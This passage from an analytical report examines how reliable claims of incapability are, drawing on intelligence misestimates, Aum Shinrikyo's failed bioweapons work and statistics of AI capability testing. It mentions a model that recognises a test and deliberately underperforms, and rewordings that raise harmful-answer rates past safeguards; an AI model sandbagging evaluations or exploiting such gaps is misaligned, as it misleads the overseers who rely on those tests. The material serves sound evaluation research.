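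The last recurring error, treating an old estimate as current, has little to do with mirror-imaging. Each time American analysts reissued the 1953 date, it looked like a fresh judgment, although much of the geology behind it dated from before the war. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people tend to fit new information into what they already believe, as the analysts did with the German shipments. The event that supports an estimate can also make it out of date. In two cases, the defender's best evidence of the adversary's weakness was a fight that the adversary could also learn from. After Na San, the French believed that a fortified camp would hold, but the Viet Minh had learned what they would need to take one. The fighting of May 2021 reassured the Israeli army but, by the army's own later account, left Hamas stronger.

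## How often such judgments err, and in which direction

The five cases above are famous because the judgments failed. Legislatures and journalists investigate intelligence agencies after a disaster, but not when analysts correctly judge an adversary incapable. Measuring how often such judgments err requires a list of estimates or actors compiled without regard to the outcome. Research on American estimates of foreign nuclear weapons programmes comes closest to this, because the agencies wrote their judgments down and have since released many of the papers. The researchers who have reviewed these estimates disagree about the direction of the errors.

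### Counts of nuclear estimates

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published the best-known count in 2014 as *Misestimation*. An earlier conference version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers sixteen of the twenty-five states that may have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It finds that overestimates of a state's progress were far more common than either underestimates or correct estimates. Koch's *Weapons grade*, a magazine article about Montgomery's research, reports overestimates for nine of the sixteen states, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

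The 2006 paper attributes the errors mainly to policy, and also to cultural, organisational and institutional biases. Koch cites Montgomery's example of North Korea. In the 1990s, when there was some diplomacy between the two governments, American analysts generally thought that North Korea could make a few bombs from plutonium. When relations worsened in the early 2000s, the analysts warned of a second, secret programme to enrich uranium. Montgomery wrote in June 2010 that assessments of North Korea "seem to track policy closely", and Koch calls the enrichment claim dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges for enriching uranium. The earlier warnings may still have exaggerated the programme's size and pace, but whether an estimate seems wrong depends on when one judges it.

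In an article for Good Authority, Alex Bollfrass reports nearly the opposite after comparing Cold War estimates by American, British, and West and East German intelligence. Bollfrass calculates that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, and that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Bollfrass calls the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 a major exception and says that US intelligence underestimated both Pakistan and North Korea. The two studies therefore differ on the direction of the error for North Korea.

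Montgomery's and Bollfrass's figures probably disagree partly because they count different things. Montgomery counts countries, so one that analysts misjudged weighs as much as one they got right for thirty years. Bollfrass's percentage is a share of estimates, and a country can have dozens of those, many of them easy. Abbot Smith, who helped write the CIA's National Intelligence Estimates, tried to calculate an accuracy score for them and gave up. Smith (1969), in *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates*, put the number of separate judgments since 1950 at 25,000 or more, and doubted that even a score of 95% would be anything to be proud of, because most of the judgments were "simply too easy". Accuracy also changes over time. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, which scores American predictions country by country, has fewer false alarms in the 1960s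 than in the late 1950s.

The reliability of an inability argument depends on how often actors judged incapable turn out to be capable, which neither study measures. Montgomery and Mount sampled states that may have tried to build a bomb, so they left out every state that analysts rightly dismissed and that never tried. Bollfrass's 90% covers all sorts of estimates, including correct judgments that a country was making progress.

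### Two overestimates and what they cost

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. In December, American analysts projected that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the implied "missile gap". In September 1961, American intelligence agencies used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

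According to Smith, the analysts had almost no hard information beyond the fact of the successful test, so they asked the best American missile experts how many missiles a country could manufacture in a given time after such a test. The resulting estimate was too high because it assumed the Soviet Union would build missiles as fast as it could, and it did not. The 1953 date for the Soviet bomb also came from a calculation about industrial resources, but that calculation underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could build one.

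Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, writes in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that estimators leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean some unnecessary insurance. Garthoff objects that they treated Soviet forces as a fixed quantity, when Soviet programmes were partly reactions to American ones. Kennedy expanded the American missile force even though the gap turned out to be in America's favour, and many historians think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the Soviet shortage. So the extra American missiles, meant as insurance, may have added to the danger. The analysts then erred the other way. A senator complained that later estimates of the Soviet missile force were far too low, and Smith accepted this as "a just criticism".

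American intelligence agencies later erred in both directions on Iraq, this time underestimating it first. They missed much of its nuclear programme before 1991. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear part. After the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, their inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The war and its aftermath killed more than 4,000 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

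Analysts knew that Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so they took the lack of evidence for weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. Iraq could have done almost nothing to change their minds, short of giving a full and believable account of its past. Montgomery regards Iraq as a case of politicised intelligence. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that it had found no analysts who changed their judgments under political pressure, but that the atmosphere had not encouraged scepticism. The two views are compatible if analysts already expected to find weapons and nobody above them wanted to hear otherwise.

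Even if American analysts overestimated foreign weapons programmes more often than not, AI developers may not err in the same direction, because their incentives differ. An intelligence agency usually gets much more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. A company assessing its own model has nearly the opposite incentive, because a finding of inability lets it release the model without costly safeguards.

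Overconfidence is a separate problem from consistently estimating too high or too low. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, found that they shared the general public's biases in judging uncertainty, despite strong incentives to be accurate. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. An assessor who is 90% sure of each premise of an inability argument may therefore have less reason for confidence than the product of those figures suggests, though the training result implies that part of this error is quick to fix.

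### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese religious group with thousands of members, a lot of money and some young scientists, tried to make both biological and chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). An earlier sarin attack, in Matsumoto in June 1994, had killed seven people within days. The group's biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

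Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the most detailed investigation of why Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program failed. His team interviewed key members of the group, some of them on death row, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the results as *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, earlier writing had focused on the chemical attacks and the group's strangeness, and much less on the biological failure.

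Danzig explains the difference between Aum's chemical and biological work by the kind of skill each needed. Danzig said of biological work, "You need to have a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). But a chemist with the right training can follow a recipe, and Aum had one. The group's organisation made the difference larger. Its strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund ambitious projects but hard to judge honestly how they were going. The leaders gave the sensitive work to a small circle of trusted followers, which kept it secret but limited the skill they could draw on.

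Aum is a mixed case because, with the same motive and money, it failed with biological weapons but carried out a mass-casualty attack by other means. An assessor in early 1994 who knew about all of its biological failures could have correctly concluded that it was unlikely to kill many people that way. From much the same evidence, the assessor might also have concluded that Aum could not carry out a mass-casualty attack at all, and would have been wrong within months. Nobody seems to have made either judgment, because the authorities did not seriously investigate the group's weapons work until late.

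Aum's Tokyo attack also led to errors in the other direction, overestimates of the threat. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that prominent American politicians and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) notes that in 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted one by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. No such biological attack came. Adalja says the usual explanation for such forecasts is that laboratory methods have become simpler and dangerous organisms occur widely in nature, but this leaves out whatever Aum lacked.

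### The argument from tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, has given the fullest account of why a bioweapons programme can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail. Her paper *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) argues that success also depends on intangible factors, such as tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing a thing and cannot easily put into words, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Her later book of the same name draws on archives and on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It concludes that these programmes were long and expensive, and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they invested.

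She argues that written instructions leave out much of what an experienced worker does, often because the worker is unaware of doing it. Others learn it by working alongside that person, so the skill belongs partly to the team and may be lost when the team breaks up. A team working in secret cannot freely consult outsiders, and managers who divide the work into sealed compartments stop members from learning from each other. She also argues that new technology does not necessarily help, because it brings problems that need their own expertise. According to a summary by George Mason University (2024), she thinks this applies to AI too, and that even thorough knowledge of civilian biology doesn't easily carry over to weapons.

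If she is right, an inability argument about a small group can rest on an explanation of why the group is likely to keep failing even with more money, which is a firmer basis than its record so far. Studies of nuclear programmes have similar findings. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans studies Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina, and argues that rulers in developing countries often thwart their own programmes by undermining their scientists' professionalism. Montgomery adds that foreign help is often counterproductive, noting that Libya and Iraq failed despite plenty of it.

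Most of the evidence, however, comes from state programmes, which aimed to produce weapons that an army could store and rely on. A terrorist group might be content with much less, so a programme that fell short of military requirements could still have produced something that kills people. The Soviet programme faced every difficulty the book describes and still produced biological weapons on a large scale. Lack of tacit knowledge therefore looks more like an obstacle that a patient and well-funded actor can overcome than an absolute limit.

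The sharpest reply comes from the American research organisation RAND. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments of AI models rely on the tacit knowledge barrier without good grounds and so create a false sense of security. It cites the Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb in 2011 without formal expertise in the field. It also cites past efforts to write down biology laboratory procedures as evidence that much supposedly tacit knowledge can be put into words, in which case a language model can pass it on. Finally, it argues that developers' benchmarks are too imperfect to show that models offer little help.

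The Norwegian case is good evidence against the idea that an untrained individual cannot do demanding technical work. It is weaker evidence about biology, because the work was chemical and Aum's record suggests that the two fields differ in this respect. The point about written procedures is more relevant to the dispute, but a complete description of a skill does not guarantee that a reader can perform it. A model that answers questions and corrects mistakes might do better than a written description. Neither side can settle that question from history, so researchers have run trials with human participants.

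### Why there is no base rate

To see what a base rate would require, suppose that assessors have made N judgments that some actor cannot do something, and that a share e of them are wrong. Of the actors they wrongly judged incapable, a share a go on to do the thing, and the public learns of a share d of those cases. The number of known failures, F, is then

F = N × e × a × d

and the error rate is

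e = F / (N × a × d)

Known failures alone do not give the error rate, because historians do not know how many such judgments were made, how often actors wrongly judged incapable go on to act, or how often the public finds out when they do. For example, if 500 judgments had led to five known failures, the error rate would be 1% if every wrongly judged actor acted and became known, but 10% if only one in ten did.

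N is hard to establish because most "cannot" judgments are never written down. Analysts leave an actor off a list or, as with Aum, no one assesses it. The other terms depend on what actors choose to do and how well they conceal it. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* describes how Israel's nuclear programme escaped detection for more than five years after the decision to begin it. Iraq's pre-1991 programme might have stayed hidden for years longer if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before disclosing the programme in 1993. A count of known programmes misses any that ended undiscovered, and those are likely to include some of the worst underestimates.

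A judgment that an actor *can* do something is also hard to check. In *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), which the CIA released in a fuller version in February 2026, American analysts judged that all eight potential nuclear powers they examined (China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany) had the physical and financial resources to build nuclear weapons within about a decade. Three eventually built them. The other five very likely had the means and decided against it. The paper would therefore look like a large overestimate if it were scored as a forecast, even though its assessment of ability might contain no error.

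Estimates can also change the outcomes they predict. Smith gives the example of a "probable" event that doesn't happen because the government read the estimate and took steps to prevent it. An agency that correctly warned of a danger may then look alarmist. A "cannot" judgment has the opposite effect, since a government that accepts it has less reason to take precautions, and an underestimated actor will face fewer obstacles.

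### Which judgments held

American intelligence concluded during the Second World War that the Germans were well behind in the race for an atomic bomb, and events confirmed this "cannot" judgment. War on the Rocks contrasts it with the failure to foresee the Soviet test five years later. The contrast is useful because the same country was assessing the same weapon. Historians in Jackson's *Book Review Roundtable* discuss Vince Houghton's explanation that General Leslie Groves ran the effort against Germany centrally, while nobody had that authority after the war. It seems to me at least as important that American investigators followed the Allied armies into Europe, where they could seize German papers and question German physicists. They had no such access in the Soviet Union.

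Other cases fit the idea that direct evidence of the programme matters most. Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap. Bollfrass found that stricter international inspections went with more accurate estimates, even though inspectors mostly checked the accounts of declared sites. But more information was not always enough. Israel, for example, had Hamas's own plan and still dismissed it. Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes, and for those that relied heavily on imports, even though one might expect foreign suppliers to leave a trail.

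A judgment that an actor cannot do something may also be safer when it rests on missing skill and poor organisation than when it rests on missing materials. The Soviets and the Viet Minh both got round the shortages of materials and transport that were expected to stop them. Aum's biologists and Libya's nuclear engineers had money and equipment but could not use them well.

The support for this is thin. It comes from a handful of cases that scholars explained after they knew the result, and almost any failed project looks badly organised in retrospect. An outsider would also have struggled to see the difference beforehand, since Aum's chemists and biologists worked for the same leader under the same secrecy. Hamas is again the clearest counterexample. Israeli officers had watched the group for years, yet they misjudged its skill and organisation and wrongly called its invasion plan unrealistic.

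## What a run of failed tests shows

Unlike intelligence analysts, who could rarely test an adversary, developers can run an AI system on the same task many times. The claim that the system cannot do the task therefore often starts from a record of many attempts and no successes. Such a record is good evidence that success is uncommon under the test conditions, but it is not enough to show inability, because a real actor may make more attempts than the testers did, try other methods, or face a different task.

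### How high the success rate could still be

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with a fixed probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the next. The probability of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n failures can ask how large p could be before that record became surprising. If "surprising" means a probability below 5%, they solve

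(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and get the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 runs this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use the same approximation for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

After 60 straight failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 4.9%. A system with a higher success rate would fail all 60 tests less than 5% of the time, but this does not imply a 95% probability that the true rate is below 4.9%.

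An actor with 100 independent attempts at a rate of 4.9% would succeed at least once with a probability of about 99%. More generally, if testers saw n failures and the actor gets k attempts, the data allow the actor a chance of success as high as

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

If every test run fails and the actor makes as many attempts as the testers did, the upper bound on the actor's chance of succeeding at least once is 95%, at 95% confidence. To keep that bound under 5%, testers need about 58 failed runs for every attempt the actor will make, or about 5,840 runs for 100 attempts. The number of attempts an actor can make depends on the resources each one takes and on whether a failure exposes the actor.

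*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to public sets of test prompts. One common set has 520 harmful requests, and a model that gives no harmful answer to any of them could still have a harmful-answer rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the model would still get through all 520 requests without a harmful answer 59% of the time.

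These figures are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower or exactly zero. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that cannot take in sound. Sixty failed attempts at transcribing speech would give GPT-2 the same 4.9% bound as a model that was merely bad at it. We can believe GPT-2's rate is zero because we know how it works, and no number of failures could replace that knowledge. For most dangerous tasks, nobody understands current models well enough to make such an argument.

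### What happened when researchers kept trying

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems on a single attempt and 7.1% within 10,000. A tester who ran it once on each of 60 randomly chosen problems would therefore see no success about 99% of the time. On real software bugs, where each attempt took many steps, a larger model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

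Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, although repeated attempts raised one model's score on mathematics from 0.27% to 57%. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training had included too little code. So a long run of failures is sometimes a sign of a real gap in ability, but a single attempt would have shown little difference between Pythia and Gemma, which could solve some of the problems.

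An actor also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of the mathematics problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues used common automatic methods to pick one answer per problem, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. Repetition is therefore most useful where success is easy to check, such as when the task is to write a program that runs. An inability claim about such a task needs many more failed runs to support it than one about a task where the actor can't tell a good result from a bad one.

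### When attempts are related or tasks differ

The formula assumes independent attempts, but attempts by one model tend to fail for the same reason. A model that lacks a fact it needs will lack it on the sixtieth attempt as well as the first. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, in which n runs that come in groups of m, with correlation ρ inside each group, count as roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

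independent runs. With six tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.1, the 60 runs count as about 32, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to about 9%. If all 60 runs would succeed or fail together, they count as one, and the bound is 95%.

Failures that share a cause are weaker evidence for the testers, but repetition also helps the actor less. If one missing fact blocks every attempt, another hundred identical attempts will fail too, and the 99% figure above is far too high. The main concern is then an actor who changes something, perhaps by looking up the fact or dividing the task differently. Testers therefore learn more from 60 varied attempts than from repeating one attempt 60 times.

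Real attackers also learn from their failures, as the Viet Minh did after Na San, but the usual statistics leave this out. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) still treats repeated runs on a task as independent, with the same success rate each time. Kaur's stricter advice for human testers is to count a hundred prompts as one trial if the expert adapts each prompt to the previous answer.

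The other assumption, equal difficulty, matters when testers pool different tasks. If a model fails 60 different tasks, with one run of each, the 4.9% bound applies to its average success rate over tasks of that kind. The model could still always succeed at about 5% of such tasks and always fail the other 95%. Repeated attempts would not help an actor who has to do one particular task from the 95%, but an actor who is free to choose among many targets needs to find only one task that the model can do.

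*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out how unequal difficulty affects the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts at each. On any single problem that a model can sometimes solve, the chance that every attempt has failed falls exponentially with k. The average over many problems falls much more slowly, because a small share of problems with tiny success rates stay unsolved through a great many attempts. When enough problems have success rates close to zero, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, where b depends on how the rates are spread near zero. If b is 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many attempts cuts the unsolved share to a tenth. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same relationship.

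Success over many attempts therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks, where a short test records only zeros. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) used up to about a hundred attempts per problem to predict success over as many as 1,000, and compared the predictions with records of 10,000 attempts. One earlier method sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Another consistently predicted rates that were too low for large numbers of attempts, which is the dangerous direction for a safety case. Their own method, which fits a smooth curve to the spread of difficulty and uses more of its attempts on the hardest problems, came closest to the true figures. However, it assumes that every problem has a success rate above zero, so it can estimate how soon a rare success will come but cannot show that a task is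 impossible.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, looked for a way to forecast what such a small test would miss. For each prompt, they measured the probability p that the model gives an unwanted answer, which can be above zero even if every answer the testers sampled was harmless. They converted each probability into a score,

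ψ = −log(−log p)

Statistical theory suggests that the highest score among n prompts rises roughly linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger n.

Their main experiment used requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability for any prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that were within a factor of ten, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

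This is useful for ranking risks, but it is weak evidence that something will not happen. Jones and colleagues never forecast beyond about a thousand times the number of prompts they tested, and a widely used model receives far more than that. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so the results do not cover attackers who adapt. For most of the work, they measured the probability of one particular answer, because sampling every possible harmful answer required too much computation.

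In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five safety-trained models, with no tricks in the wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. They also showed that testers can estimate how often these rare answers occur with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often and correcting for the difference.

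The 74% figure deserves some caution because another AI model judged which answers were harmful. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if the tested model gave no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Their two ways of estimating the rates both rely on this judge, so agreement between them doesn't show that the judge is accurate.

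The result on wording is harder to dismiss. When another model rephrased each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, the estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the rate for the model Phi-4 went from about one in a million to 19%. Ten thousand runs of a single wording can therefore give a precise rate for that wording that is far off for other wordings of the same request.

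Both studies mainly measured how often models trained to refuse fail to refuse, so they are evidence about safeguards rather than inability. The sampling arithmetic is the same for ability, but the method of Angell and colleagues may not carry over, because it needs an altered model that succeeds at the task more often. If nobody can produce a version that ever succeeds, there are no successes to correct, and the estimate is zero whether the true rate is zero or very small.

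### How far a failed test should change the odds

An inability argument often depends mainly on whether the system has the capability at all. A failed test should lower the probability that it does, and should lower it more if the test was likely to reveal the capability had it been there.

Suppose an assessor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model has some capability, and the test would reveal it 70% of the time. The model fails. Either it has the capability and the test missed it, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or it lacks the capability, with probability 0.8. The chance that it has the capability despite failing is

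0.06 / (0.06 + 0.80) ≈ 7%

If the test would reveal the capability 95% of the time, the same failure leaves a probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.80), or about 1.2%, that the model has it. The result also depends on the assessor's starting probability. If that had been 50%, as might be reasonable for a model clearly stronger than its predecessor, failing the 70% test would leave 23%.

A second failed test of the same quality would lower the 7% to about 2%, provided the two tests would miss the capability for unrelated reasons. If the same poor prompt would spoil both, the second failure would leave the figure at 7%.

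Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Kaur's version of the standard decision rule, a developer who considers an unsafe release L times as bad as an unnecessary delay should release only if the odds of danger are at most 1 to L. If L is 100 and the starting probability is 20%, the test would have to reveal the capability at least 96% of the time, so the 95% test falls just short.

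Testers seldom know how often their own test would miss a capability that is present. Kaur proposes running the same test on a model known to have the capability, as a positive control, to see how often the test reveals it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the results. By the upper-bound formula, a test that caught the capability in 20 out of 20 reference models could still miss it 14% of the time. Showing a miss rate below 5% would require 59 catches out of 59, and a developer is unlikely to have 59 substantially different models with a known dangerous capability. The estimated miss rate would also be too low for a model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, since the reference models presumably did not.

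### When failing the exercise means failing the real task

How likely a test is to reveal a capability depends partly on the proxy task. Failure is the strongest evidence of inability when the proxy is a necessary step in the real task. Long-range bombing, for example, was not a necessary step in Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel.

Balesni and colleagues describe how testers should look for such steps. Testers first draw a graph of the capabilities that could lead to harm and how these depend on each other. They then write and run tasks for each capability and combine the results into a probability that the system can do the harmful thing. In practice, testers usually leave out the graph and the explicit probabilities. Like the six premises of the standard argument, the procedure requires a complete list of dangerous capabilities and good elicitation. It also requires that the tasks cover the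 whole graph (or that failing the tested parts predicts failing the rest) and that performance on the tasks predicts performance in real use. Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed way to show that the list is complete.

A failed step blocks the actor only if every route goes through it. For example, a fraud might require a model to write a convincing message, get past a website's check for automated visitors, and collect a payment. A model that fails the website check cannot carry out the fraud alone by that route. But a person using the model can pass the check in seconds, and another website may have no check. If the testers stopped the exercise at the failed step, they learned nothing about the other two steps. A better test would give the model the result of the step it failed and let it continue.

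Testing each step separately also helps detect plans that rarely succeed. A plan with three steps, each with a 20% success rate, works 0.8% of the time if the steps are independent. Sixty runs of the whole plan would all fail 62% of the time, but a few dozen runs of each step would reveal the 20% rates. If the actor can check and repeat each step before going on, up to ten attempts at each step would complete the plan about 71% of the time, while ten attempts at the whole plan would produce at least one success only about 8% of the time. A test that requires the model to do everything correctly in one go can therefore greatly understate what a patient actor could achieve with it.

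A proxy may also contain the right steps but test them under unrepresentative conditions. Kaur compared two common sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This difference from ordinary use is expected, since the prompts are meant to imitate attackers. No large public collection of real attacks exists, so it is unknown whether the test prompts resemble them. Without some reason to think they do, a clean result on the test prompts sets no limit on the rate in use.

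### Threats nobody thought to test

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish only a lower bound on what a system can do. This is compatible with the upper bound above, which applies only to the success rate on one kind of task under fixed conditions. The paper is about capability under any conditions, which no number of failed runs can limit.

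They add that testers can investigate only the threats they have imagined. An AI system learns from different material than any person does, and may be good at things that no human expert would think to check. Their example is a language model that has also trained on genetic data and might notice biological threats that people miss. A model might also fail each part of a dangerous task in separate tests, yet learn what it needs from the material it encounters while doing the whole task. These possibilities are hard to weigh because anyone can raise them against any test. They are most serious for models whose abilities differ most from those of the people testing them.

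Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing for human misuse could work in principle if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match states, whose abilities are partly secret. Testers may also have something attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose that advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights. When the concern is an AI system acting on its own, testers would have to outdo the system itself, which might make better use of its abilities than any tester has.

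## When testers do not get the model's best performance

The elicitation gap, the difference between what a model can do and what a test shows, usually has ordinary causes. Testers may write a poor prompt, stop the model before it has finished, or skip the task-specific training that a determined user would give it. They may also test a version that its developer has since replaced. Sometimes the test itself is faulty.

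A fault in the scoring program can look like a failure by the model. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues could use only 86 of them in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), because the scoring program did not reliably return a score for the other three. If they had counted those three as failures, a perfect model would have scored just under 97%. A refusal can also look like a failure. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them.

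Nearly all of these problems lower the score, so running more tests does not average them out. (The main exception is when a model has seen the test questions in training, which raises its score.) *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that providers publish their capability results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions.

### Early estimates of the gap

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first broad estimate of how much people can improve a finished model cheaply. They surveyed techniques of five kinds: giving the model tools such as a web browser, prompting it better, building agent software around it, choosing the best of several answers, and fine-tuning it on better data. Each technique came with results on different benchmarks, so they converted the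 improvements into a common unit. Suppose that a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with the help of the technique, and that a model without the technique would need a larger amount C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is then

gain = C′ / C

Toolformer, for instance, was a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain on those questions was more than 20. Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1% as much computing as the original training.

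Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. They took most of their data from the papers that introduced each technique, and those papers probably favour techniques that worked and the tasks where they worked best. The gains are also specific to certain tasks. A calculator might improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the training would, but it would not improve the model's general ability by that much. In the survey's most extreme case, training a model to follow instructions was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training for that task, but it gave no gain on many other language tests.

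Even so, the survey gave good reason to expect models to become more capable after their developers tested them. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", much like the safety margin that Clymer and colleagues proposed a year later. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran preliminary experiments on agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate roughly how large such a margin should be.

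Researchers have since applied the same unit to newer techniques. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) found gains of roughly 10 on three science and mathematics benchmarks for early models that "reason" at length before answering. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues have revisited the question for agent software, which has become much more complex since 2023.

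### The same models with larger budgets

A tester cannot learn from compute-equivalent gains whether a particular failure would have become a success with more effort. Finding out requires running the same models on the same tasks under different limits. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute (AISI), did this by varying the limit on how much computing a model could use while working on a task. They measured computing in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write.

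The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The researchers ran these on five benchmarks and added AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to twelve models. The runs on the five main benchmarks differed from ordinary testing in three ways. The token limit was higher, in most cases far above the usual one. When a run grew too long for the model's working memory, software replaced the early part with a summary the model had written. The model could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that its answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at each task under each condition.

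| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points | Models still improving at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Four of six, some only with or only without feedback |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mainly the newer ones |
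| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Opus 4.6, and Opus 4 with feedback |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3, on its own scale | None |
| 71 capture-the-flag exercises (cybersecurity) | – | 50 million | Not calculated | All ten |
| The Last Ones (simulated attack on a company network) | – | 100 million | Not calculated | Three of five |

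Models varied widely around these averages, with a spread of about 11 points either way for FrontierMath and 10 for Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath result also comes from only twelve problems.

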